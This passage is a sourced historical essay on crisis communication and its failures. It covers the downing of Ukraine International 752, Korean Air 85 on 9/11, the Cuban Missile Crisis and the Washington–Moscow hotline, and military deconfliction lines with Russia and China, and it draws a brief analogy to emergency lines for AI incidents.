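At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American forces used. Expecting retaliation, it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile launchers to positions around Tehran. It did not close the airspace. Ukraine International 752 took off from Tehran's main airport at 06:12 with 176 people on board. Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the work of a forensic team with access to classified intelligence, sets out what followed, partly from Iran's own reports:

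- 06:13:56. A missile operator classifies the climbing airliner as a threat.
- 06:14:19. By Iran's account, he sends the target's details to his coordination centre. The centre's recordings contain no such message.
- 06:14:39. Having received no answer, he fires.
- 06:15:09. He fires a second missile.
- 06:18:23. The aircraft hits the ground.

Twenty seconds passed between the message and the first launch. The operator could not talk to the airliner, and the civil controllers at the airport, who could, did not know that anyone was aiming at it. The coordination centre could have identified the aircraft in one sentence. Janes (2020) points out that the centre had cleared the same flight for take-off four minutes earlier, so it might also have realised that the launcher was misaligned.

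That misalignment explains much of the error. Iran says the launcher's direction indicator was off by 105 degrees, and the Canadian team found this consistent with the evidence. An aircraft leaving the airport to the south-east would have seemed to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. But the fault should also have distorted the apparent directions of earlier flights. Nine had left the airport that morning, four of them after 04:54, when Iran says the unit moved to a new position. Iran maintains that the launcher was on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. The Canadian team doubts this and concludes that the unit's commanders very likely missed repeated chances to notice the fault.

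Iran's rules did not allow an operator who could not reach the coordination centre to fire, according to the Iranian report that World of Aviation quotes. The operator, frightened and under great pressure, fired anyway. An Iranian general said afterwards that he had ten seconds to decide. Iran's own timeline gives him longer, though not long enough to repair a communications fault. Iranian officers suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had caused the fault. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought overload plausible. Emergency lines for AI incidents would face the same difficulty, since an incident that alarms many people at once will also overload the line. The parties therefore have to agree in advance what an unanswered call means.

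At 03:40 the FAA had issued a warning that barred American airlines from the region because of the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine International was not on the distribution list.

Iranian officials then damaged their credibility by denying for three days that any missile had been involved, even though an airline pilot approaching Tehran had told the control tower that he had seen missiles. When Iran later published an account, the Canadian team refused to take any of it at face value. The team could not confirm, for instance, that the operator had ever tried to send his message.

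### Korean Air 85: a false alarm that made another

At about 8 in the morning, Alaska time, on 11 September 2001, a technician at ARINC, which relays airlines' text messages, noticed the letters HJK, for "hijack", in a message from Korean Air 85. The Boeing 747 was carrying more than 200 people from Seoul to Anchorage, where it was to refuel. Its crew may only have been asking about the hijackings. ARINC's staff said that pilots could not type a question mark, according to an Anchorage Daily News article that the forum user Cyclic Hotline (2002) reposted under the heading *KAL whoops!*. Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz, the senior commander in Alaska, sent two F-15 fighters to follow the airliner out of sight of its passengers and crew.

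When the airliner came within radio range, a controller asked the pilot to confirm the first signal. At 9:24 the pilot set his transponder to 7500, the hijack code. Korean Air and the FAA disputed the reason for months. The airline said its pilots had followed controllers' instructions, while the FAA said no controller had asked for the code, according to CNN's *Korean Air Flight Had Close Call on 9/11* (2002). The evidence favours the airline. The Department of Defense's *Air Threat Conference Call September 11 2001 Transcript* records Schwartz saying that same morning that air traffic control had asked for the code and the aircraft had complied. In APRN's *Alaska News Nightly* (2011), the retired controller Rick Wilder called the request a direct command and said he had at first refused to pass it on.

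The text message had prompted the controller's question, which led to the code, but to anyone watching a radar screen the code looked like independent confirmation of the message. Because of the two signals, Schwartz believed for about half an hour that hijackers might be closing in on Anchorage.

According to a USA Today report reposted by the forum user csb (2002), military officers told the controllers that they would shoot the aircraft down if it did not turn away from populated areas. A controller directed the pilot north of Anchorage and then south-east towards Yakutat, a remote airport with a long runway. The pilot read the instruction back and turned. Schwartz said he began to relax only then, because the turn showed that the pilot was in control of the aircraft.

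The officers on the Pentagon call had much worse information. They heard conflicting reports about whether the airliner was answering its radio. Well into the episode, the duty officer wanted to know whether anyone had asked the crew why they were transmitting the hijack code, and told NORAD to "ask that question that has not been asked". NORAD also reported that the aircraft had rejected a diversion to Whitehorse, in Canada, and was heading for Yakutat instead. According to the Anchorage Daily News, controllers had themselves sent it to Yakutat, and chose Whitehorse only after learning that the weather at Yakutat was bad and that the aircraft had less than an hour's fuel. An officer who relied only on the call could have thought a hijacker was defying controllers when the pilot was following their instructions.

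The confusion continued in Canada. At 10:45 local time, NORAD told the police in Whitehorse to expect the airliner in an hour. Ten minutes later, Canada's transport department said it would arrive in twelve minutes, so the police abandoned their planned procedures and rushed to empty the schools. The Yukon government's *September 11, 2001 Whitehorse International Airport Emergency Public Findings Report* (2001) records that NORAD described the aircraft at 11:20 as short of fuel and not hijacked, and nine minutes later as possibly hijacked after all. The airliner landed at 11:54, close to NORAD's estimate and ninety minutes after the pilot had set the code, and the police found no hijackers.

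Korean Air 85 had far more time than the airliners over the Gulf and Tehran. Its crew could also be reached on an ordinary civil frequency, and the commander had a demand that they could meet and he could check. The ICAO interception signals contributed little. The fighters deliberately stayed out of sight for at least the early part of the pursuit, although CNN reported that they later made visual contact with the pilots.

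### Has signalling prevented shootdowns?

The system got the aircraft safely to the ground, and CNN's correspondent concluded that "the system worked that day". But a controller's question, part of that same system, had also led to the hijack code. It is also uncertain whether the turn prevented a shootdown. The controllers thought the military was close to firing. Schwartz said that his forces were prepared to act, but that action became less imminent as the morning went on. The case supports the modest claim that a two-way exchange reassured a commander who had a serious reason to consider firing.

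Other incidents give similar support. On the same day, fighters followed an Asiana cargo jet whose pilot had not turned as directed because he did not understand the controllers. The Pentagon transcript also records that Alaskan commanders diverted two F-15s towards an unknown aircraft, expecting to intercept it at 21:26 UTC. At 21:27 they identified it as a small Cessna and judged it no threat. In August 2005, Greek fighter pilots drew alongside a Helios Airways airliner that had stopped answering its radio and saw a pilot slumped at the controls, which they could not have learned by radio. The airliner ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board, but the Greek authorities at least knew that the crew was incapacitated. In each case the interceptors learned something useful, but it is harder to show that someone would otherwise have fired.

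Relying on signals is also risky because a crew may misunderstand them. In February 1973, Israeli fighters intercepted a Libyan airliner that had strayed over Sinai. In daylight, the fighters came close enough for the pilots to see one another and signalled the airliner to land. Its crew saw the signals but did not understand who was giving them or why. They seem to have thought they were over Egypt, and they turned west instead of landing. The Israelis took this for an attempt to escape and shot at the aircraft, and 108 people died.

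Nobody can count the shootdowns that signals have prevented, because that would require knowing what each commander would have done without them. A large number of peaceful interceptions does not solve this problem. Japan and NATO together report about 1,000 a year. Suppose that, without signals, one interception in 1,000 would end in a shootdown (an invented rate). If signals had no effect, the chance of 1,000 interceptions without a shootdown would still be about 37% (0.999^1,000). For 3,000 interceptions, it would be about 5%. Even a record of 3,000 peaceful interceptions might have another explanation, for example that commanders were cautious or that most of the intercepted aircraft were military ones on familiar flights.

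Records are also uneven. A shootdown leaves wreckage, victims and usually an official inquiry. An interception that ends safely after a fighter pilot rocks his wings and the other pilot replies may leave only a line in a classified log, as may a telephone call between Tokyo and Khabarovsk that clears up a navigation error. The public therefore hears about failures and a few dramatic near misses, which are a poor sample for estimating how well the system works.

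The best reason to think signalling helps is that it can provide information the defenders lacked in the fatal cases. A fighter crew beside Iran Air 655 would have seen an Airbus, and one beside flight 752 would have seen that it was not a cruise missile. But a surface missile crew usually works from a radar screen, with nobody alongside the target, and may have less time than a fighter needs to take off. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down an allied aircraft, a British Tornado. For such crews, the useful protections are a working link to civil air traffic control and closed airspace.

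On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, an Embraer 190, was trying to land at Grozny in southern Russia while Russian air defences were engaging Ukrainian drones. Its crew had lost satellite navigation. After something damaged the aircraft's controls, they flew across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died. Russia's aviation agency first suggested a bird strike. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, in February 2025, described holes in the airframe and fragments of foreign metal, but did not say whose weapon had caused them. In October 2025, President Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. Drone attacks near airports make such errors more likely because defenders have good reason to expect hostile aircraft in airspace that airliners are also using.

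## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Washington–Moscow hotline

In October 1962 the American and Soviet leaders had days to decide, unlike the missile operator near Tehran, who had seconds and could not reach his own headquarters. Each country had an embassy in the other's capital, but a letter between the leaders could take half a day to arrive. American reconnaissance aircraft had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdraw the missiles.

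### Half a day for a letter

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter that hinted at a deal. If the United States promised not to invade Cuba, he wrote, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff translated it, encoded it and cabled it in sections. According to the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the first section reached Washington at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m. The copy of the cable in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) shows that the White House had it at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the messenger delivered it.

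Translation probably took up the smaller part of this time. The embassy dated its cable 7 p.m. Moscow time, a little over two hours after the letter arrived, which suggests that encoding and transmission took most of the rest. *The Hot Line Established* (Dead Presidents Daily, 2007) quotes a New York Times article of the period, which reported that diplomatic messages travelled over normal commercial channels. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

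The delay also affected how Kennedy's advisers understood the offer. On the morning of 27 October, Radio Moscow broadcast a second message from Khrushchev that also demanded the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev issued the messages about a day apart, but Kennedy received them about half a day apart. His advisers had to work out whether the second replaced the first before they had answered either.

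Both leaders began to send messages through the news media because it was faster. On the evening of 27 October 1962, Kennedy's staff cabled his answer to Moscow, gave a copy to the Soviet embassy and released the text to the press. The next morning Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he would dismantle the missile sites. Kennedy replied the same day, explaining that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not reached him. Kennedy was also willing to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, but only if Moscow kept this secret, so he could not broadcast the offer and sent his brother Robert to tell Dobrynin in person.

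Some of the people carrying messages knew very little about the crisis, and faster cables would not have corrected that. *Embassy Moscow* (Mullins, 2013) describes how Kennedy kept the US embassy in Moscow unaware of the crisis until the evening before his speech. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had been denying in good faith that the missiles existed, because his government had not told him about them.

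### An American aircraft over Siberia

At 4 a.m. Washington time on 27 October, Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft. He was to fly near the North Pole and collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Compasses are unreliable there, so he navigated by the stars until the northern lights dazzled him. According to Dobbs (2008), a journalist who reconstructed the flight from the pilot's journals and newly found documents, Maultsby was more than a thousand miles off course when he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula at 11:59 a.m., the time he should have been landing in Alaska.

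At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down. The American air defence command in Alaska sent two F-102 fighters to guide him home and keep the Soviet fighters away. Because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and Maultsby's flight, knew roughly where he was because its listening posts were intercepting radio reports between the Soviet air defence stations tracking him. But telling him his position might have revealed that the Americans could read those reports. Separately, a navigator in Alaska noticed the sun rising and asked Maultsby by radio whether he could see it. He could not, which meant he was far to the west. Navigators there told him to turn left until the constellation Orion was off his right wingtip.

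Meanwhile, an unfamiliar voice on the radio used Maultsby's call sign and told him to turn right, which would have taken him deeper into Soviet territory. Dobbs presumes the caller was Soviet. Maultsby challenged the caller with a code that a genuine operator would have known, received no answer and ignored the instructions.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learned of the flight at 1:41 p.m., about 100 minutes after Maultsby had crossed the border. He telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. By then the U-2 had run out of fuel and was gliding towards Alaska, where it landed safely at 2:25. Even the colonel in charge of Maultsby's unit learned of the mission only when headquarters called to ask what his aircraft was doing over Russia. "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. McNamara then ordered back a second U-2 that was on its way to the pole.

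An air force general recalled in 1975 that McNamara had shouted that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but National Security Archive (2008) points out that no hotline existed yet. A hotline would have been of little use for most of the intrusion anyway, because nobody in the White House knew it was happening. If Khrushchev had asked Kennedy at 12:30 whether an American aircraft was over Siberia, Kennedy could have honestly denied it, and the Soviet radar operators watching the aircraft would have concluded that he was lying.

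Khrushchev asked in his broadcast the next morning whether the flight was a provocation, and pointed out that his forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that he regretted the incident and that the pilot had made a serious navigational error while sampling the air. His explanation reached Moscow more than a day after the aircraft had landed.

The same day in the Atlantic, an American destroyer dropped practice depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface. The submarine's captain could not contact Moscow, thought that war might have begun and considered firing a nuclear torpedo, according to an article by Dobbs in Military History. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals a few days earlier, but Soviet submariners later said it never reached them. Dobbs concludes that the real danger in 1962 came from incidents like these, because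 neither leader fully controlled his own forces.

### Text, cable and paper tape

The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. The memorandum required each to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The link has never been a telephone line, as Electrospaces (2012) explains, although films usually show a red telephone. It began with teleprinters, which send typed text along a wire and print it at the other end.

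The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The backup was sensible, since a bulldozer driver in Denmark and a farmer ploughing a field in Finland each cut the cable by accident.

Washington and Moscow needed a shared encryption method that would not reveal either side's best methods to the other. They chose the one-time pad, which is simple and, if used correctly, unbreakable. A teleprinter represents each character as five pulses that are either on or off, written here as ones and zeros. A machine compares these with five random pulses from a paper tape and sends a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. If the character is 10110 and the tape reads 01101, the machine sends 11011. The receiving machine uses an identical tape to turn this back into 10110. A spy who intercepts 11011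 learns nothing about the character, because each of the 32 possibilities matches an equally likely key. The method fails if anyone copies the tape or uses it twice, so each government regularly delivered fresh tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. A message that decoded properly had almost certainly come from the other terminal, but its contents could still be untrue.

The governments preferred text because they thought speech too easy to misunderstand. A leader on the telephone depends on an interpreter working at speed and may say something rash. With text, each side could choose its words carefully in its own language, and the receiver could use translators it trusted and check the original if the translation looked alarming. But a written message has no tone of voice. In June 1967 American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet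 premier. The answer was "Comrade Kosygin", so President Johnson's first message began that way. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, said later that the Soviets wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

Operators tested the link every hour. The Americans sent baseball scores and passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, according to kiji.is; the Soviets sent Russian classics. The tests would soon reveal a broken cable, but they did not cover the whole route to the president, because the American terminal was in the Pentagon. When McNamara learned that the line ended there, he had it extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident, a website on the events of June 1967.

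In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits to the hotline, one through the American-led Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya II, according to the annex published by the Federation of American Scientists. The satellites came into service in 1978 and made the Tangier radio circuit unnecessary. The State Department's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines, which were faster and could send maps and drawings. Since 2008 the two governments have exchanged messages by secure e-mail.

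### June 1967: explaining a flight of aircraft

The first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, the opening day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged twenty messages before the fighting ended, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. American officials noted times on seven of the Soviet messages. Those times, published in the department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* and related records, show how much faster the new link was.

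| Message (Washington time) | Sent or handed over | Reached the White House or president | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's letter, 26 October 1962 | 9:43 a.m. | 9:15 p.m. | 11 h 32 min |
| Kosygin, 6 June 1967 | 6:07 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | 8 min |
| Kosygin, 7 June | 8:18 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | 16 min |
| Kosygin, 8 June | 9:48 a.m. | 10:31 a.m. | 43 min |
| Kosygin, 8 June | 12:20 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 10 min |
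| Kosygin, 10 June | 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 17 min |
| Kosygin, 10 June | 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 21 min |
| Kosygin, 10 June | 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 12 min |

The comparison slightly overstates the hotline's advantage, because Khrushchev's letter was much longer. At about 60 words a minute, a teleprinter would have needed most of an hour to print it. The president also received a quick translation first, and the official one could take another two hours.

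On 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Sinai coast. The commander of the American Sixth Fleet sent armed aircraft from two carriers to defend it. Egypt had already accused the United States of joining the war on Israel's side, and American warplanes flying towards its coast could have seemed to prove the point. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of declassified documents, and the Sixth Fleet commander's telegram show what happened next, in Washington time:

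- 10:15. Foy Kohler, who had been ambassador in Moscow in 1962 and now worked at the State Department, telephones the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington. He explains that the aircraft are going only to investigate.
- 10:40. The Sixth Fleet recalls the aircraft.
- 10:45. The Pentagon receives a report from Tel Aviv that Israel attacked the ship by mistake and apologises.
- 11:00. Kohler calls the Soviet diplomat again to say that the attackers were Israeli. Johnson approves a hotline message.
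- 11:17. American operators send the message, which reaches the Moscow terminal at 11:24.
- 12:20. Kosygin replies that he has passed the information to President Nasser of Egypt.

Johnson's message described investigation as the "sole purpose" of the flight. This was not quite accurate, since the pilots had orders to use force, including destroying the attackers, if they needed to protect the ship. It was also out of date, because the fleet had recalled the aircraft 37 minutes before the message left Washington. As in 1962, the president lacked current information about his own forces. The errors did no harm, because the aircraft were not going to attack Egypt, which was what mattered to Moscow.

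Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote that day that the exchange showed one reason for having the link. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington advising Johnson, later called it a very successful use of the hotline that had made a big impression on the Russians. The hotline was probably most useful for reaching Kosygin directly. Kohler had first called an hour earlier, but the diplomat who took the call still had to relay the news to Moscow.

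### Threats over the same line

Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, a Soviet ally, Kosygin used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, if Israel did not stop within hours. He also warned that a clash with the United States could lead to catastrophe. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure that it included the word "military".

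Johnson sent a calm reply that contained no threat. He wrote that Israel had promised to cease fire and that, by its account, the shooting had now stopped. The Americans made their counter-threat with ships instead. Johnson had agreed to McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had pointed out that Soviet submarines were following the fleet and would report the turn to Moscow immediately.

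Kosygin rejected Johnson's information within minutes. He wrote that Moscow was in constant contact with Damascus and that the Israeli offensive was continuing. The hotline could not settle this disagreement, because each leader was passing on what an ally had told him. Helms tried to find friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus, and a senior American official warned the Israeli ambassador that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if Israel's assurance proved false. The tension eased when televised United Nations proceedings showed that Israel had accepted cease-fire arrangements, and the fighting died down.

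The Soviet government also had trouble communicating internally, which its teleprinter link to the White House did not fix. On 6 June Johnson proposed a resolution calling for a cease-fire and a withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. In the meantime the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations agreed to a cease-fire without a withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow. Thompson believed that the Americans would have accepted the version with a withdrawal, but they took advantage of the ambassador's concession.

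Lists of hotline uses generally include the war of October 1973, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Leonid Brezhnev, by then the Soviet leader, appears to have used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a cease-fire. But the most alarming message of that war came by telephone, not over the hotline. On the night of 24 October, Dobrynin read Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, a message in which Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the cease-fire together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to act alone. Before sending a written answer, Kissinger and his colleagues raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, expecting Moscow to notice.

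President Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to demand that the Soviet Union withdraw from Afghanistan. He and Brezhnev understood each other, but the Soviet army stayed for nine years. A hotline can deliver a threat or a protest quickly and accurately, but it cannot make the other government change its policy.

### Accidents, unidentified objects and routine notices

The 1963 memorandum covered emergencies in general and did not specify when a government had to use the link. An agreement of 30 September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war filled part of this gap. It requires each government to notify the other immediately of:

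- an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon;
- unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect;
- signs of interference with those warning systems or with their communications.

In each case the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon is involved in an accident must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each government must also give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory toward the other. The hotline is the main channel for urgent messages under the agreement.

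The word "unexplained" means that a government has to report an event even if it doesn't yet know the cause. The agreement's weakness is that each government decides for itself whether an event could lead to war. In November 1979, a training exercise on a NORAD computer produced false warnings of a large Soviet missile attack, and American fighters took off before operators found the error. Brezhnev wrote to Carter a few days later, after the press had reported the alert, calling such mistakes extremely dangerous. American officials could argue that the agreement did not apply, because no object had existed and the alarm was soon over, but they missed an opportunity to tell Moscow about the alert before journalists did.

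Leaders are also the wrong people to handle routine notices. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the following year. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed more ambitious centres, whose officers would help to manage crises. The centres as created mainly exchange notifications, such as the date and launch area of a missile test. Their duties have since grown to cover more than sixteen agreements. Staff are on duty around the clock and use standard formats, so they can handle an ordinary launch notice without involving a president and with little translation.

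Even a correct notice cannot prevent a false alarm if it doesn't reach the people monitoring for attacks. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the northern lights. It had informed Russia in advance, but nobody passed the notice to the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine. President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. The alarm ended when the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

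In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed that they could also use the centres to ask about cyberattacks that seemed to come from each other's territory. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used this channel, which some reports called the "red phone", to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. This is the channel's best-known use, although the channel was built to clear up doubts about who was responsible and the administration had already decided that Russia was.

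### The links today

*In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013; updated May 2025), a history of the hotline, reports that it was still in use. The US and Russian presidents also have a separate secure line for speaking to each other. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said they were not using it. Presidents Trump and Putin have since spoken by telephone several times.

The risk reduction centres have less to do than they once did. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and then stopped sending notifications under it. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. On 21 November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, and nobody watching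 the launch by satellite could have seen that it did not. The Kremlin said its centre had sent Washington an automatic warning half an hour before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received a brief notice.

### Did the hotline change outcomes?

Historians disagree about how far better communications would have helped in 1962. Kennedy's advisers later believed faster messages could have shortened the crisis. Mullins thinks more open negotiation might have done so, but calls the question unanswerable. Dobbs's evidence suggests a hotline would have left some of the worst dangers in place, because the leaders did not know about the U-2 or the submarine in time. The leaders also reached a settlement without a hotline. The strongest argument for a hotline is the confusion over Khrushchev's two messages. If the first had arrived within the hour, Kennedy would have had most of a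 day to answer it before the second arrived.

Those who praised the hotline after June 1967 had helped to run the exchange, and Thompson was speaking seventeen months later. The *Liberty* message was useful, but it probably did not prevent a clash. Kohler had already telephoned the Soviet diplomat, and the aircraft had turned back. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have worried for an hour or two about a flight that never reached the coast.

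The exchange on 10 June is harder to judge. If Kosygin's threat had taken as long to arrive as Khrushchev's letter, Johnson would have read it at about 8:20 p.m., hours after the fighting had stopped, and would have had no reason to turn the fleet. But Kosygin would have spent the day without an answer after threatening to act within hours, and he might have felt obliged to act. Johnson's reply gave him a reason to wait, even though he disputed what it said. The published messages don't show that Kosygin had ordered an attack or cancelled one because of the hotline. The clearest military response to any of the twenty messages was the Sixth Fleet's turn towards the war.

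## Military lines since 1972: regular contact, and calls that went unanswered

Washington and Moscow kept their hotline for emergencies, but their ships and aircraft met far more often than their leaders corresponded. In the late 1960s these encounters grew rougher, as aircraft flew close past one another, ships bumped, and crews on both sides made threatening movements that a nervous captain could have taken for the start of an attack.

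### Two navies and a yearly meeting

The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to write the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, puts down to practical discussion away from the political limelight. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow in May 1972. According to a summary by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, each navy undertook to:

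- keep out of the other's formations and avoid manoeuvres where sea traffic is heavy;
- keep its surveillance ships at a safe distance from the ships they are watching;
- use accepted international signals when manoeuvring nearby;
- refrain from simulated attacks, from launching objects towards the other's ships and from shining lights on their bridges;
- tell ships in the area when its submarines are exercising near them.

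Aircraft commanders have to approach with the greatest caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

If either navy breaks a rule, the other complains through the naval attachés, the officers who represent their navies at the two embassies. Delegations from both navies also meet once a year to review incidents. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover civilian ships.

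The annual meeting was nearly postponed in 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and in April the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American landing ship that was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May meeting in Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, talked his superiors out of it. He argued that postponing it might let Moscow claim the United States had breached the agreement, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the social programme. This offended their hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not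 invaded Afghanistan.

John Lehman, one of Warner's later successors, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, he said, the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was praising his own navy's arrangement, and a general easing of tension in the 1970s may also have reduced incidents. But he named a change that each side had made at the other's request, which is better evidence that the arrangement worked than the overall decline is. Even so, in April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

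### Ten calls a day over Syria

Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, when an American-led coalition was already attacking Islamic State there from the air. The two air forces supported different fighters on the ground and did not coordinate strategy, but they set up a deconfliction line. It connected the Russian base in Latakia with Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, from which the Americans ran the coalition's air war, according to Gulf News' *US-Russia hotline is buzzing even after Syria strike*. By August 2017 the line was carrying 10 to 12 calls a day, American officials told Reuters, whose report VOA published.

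Officers who talk this often get to know one another, which can cause delay. On 17 September 2016 coalition aircraft bombed Syrian soldiers near Deir ez-Zor, having mistaken them for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called Al Udeid to stop the attack, but he chose to wait for his usual contact, who was away, although anyone on duty could have taken the message. American investigators found that the wait lasted 27 minutes, during which the aircraft made 15 of their 37 strikes.

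The Americans also used the line to warn the Russians on 7 April 2017, shortly before firing cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield in retaliation for a chemical attack. Russia may have had 100 troops there. None were hurt, but Russia was angry and threatened to suspend the flight safety agreement. In June, after an American pilot shot down a Syrian warplane, Russia announced that it would stop using the line. Space War's *Syria hotline for US and Russia still in use* reports that calls continued after both the April threat and the June announcement.

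The analyst Sarah Lain had expected Russia to keep using the line. In RUSI's *Is Russia Ready to Fire at U.S. Military Jets in Syria?* (2017), she said that cutting it was not in Russia's interests, partly because Moscow had become less sure how the Americans would react. Cutting it would also have immediately put Russian pilots at greater risk of a collision. Moscow could therefore protest publicly while its officers kept answering calls.

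A reply on such a line can also make violence more likely. In February 2018 several hundred fighters advanced on an American outpost near Khasham. American officers called the Russians, who said the fighters were not theirs. This left the Russian officers with no grounds for asking the Americans to hold their fire. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of the force, which included Russian mercenaries.

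### Washington calls Beijing

China and the United States signed their own maritime agreement in January 1998. Its full title, as given by FAS, refers to a "consultation mechanism". Rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and aircraft followed only in 2014. The two presidents got a secure telephone link in April 1998, and the defence ministries got one in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) compares these agreements with what happened when American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts.

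| Year | Event | Attempt at contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days and suspends military contacts |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft collide | The American ambassador calls the foreign ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
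| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | American radio messages ask for its return | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley, the top American officer, calls his Chinese counterpart | The call goes through and reassures Beijing |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, try to reach their counterparts | Neither succeeds |
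| 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin calls the defence minister | The minister refuses the call |

The 2001 case is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) reports that the EP-3 and a Chinese navy fighter collided about 65 miles off Hainan Island at 9:07 a.m. on 1 April. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. He called on the emergency frequency for permission to land, heard no reply, and landed at a military airfield on the island at 9:33. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

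The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific. He told The Wire China (2026), which gathered participants' recollections for the 25th anniversary, that the foreign ministry would not take the embassy's calls that day. At about nine in the evening it summoned him and told him that the Americans had invaded Chinese airspace, rammed a Chinese aircraft and landed without permission, and that they owed an apology and reparations.

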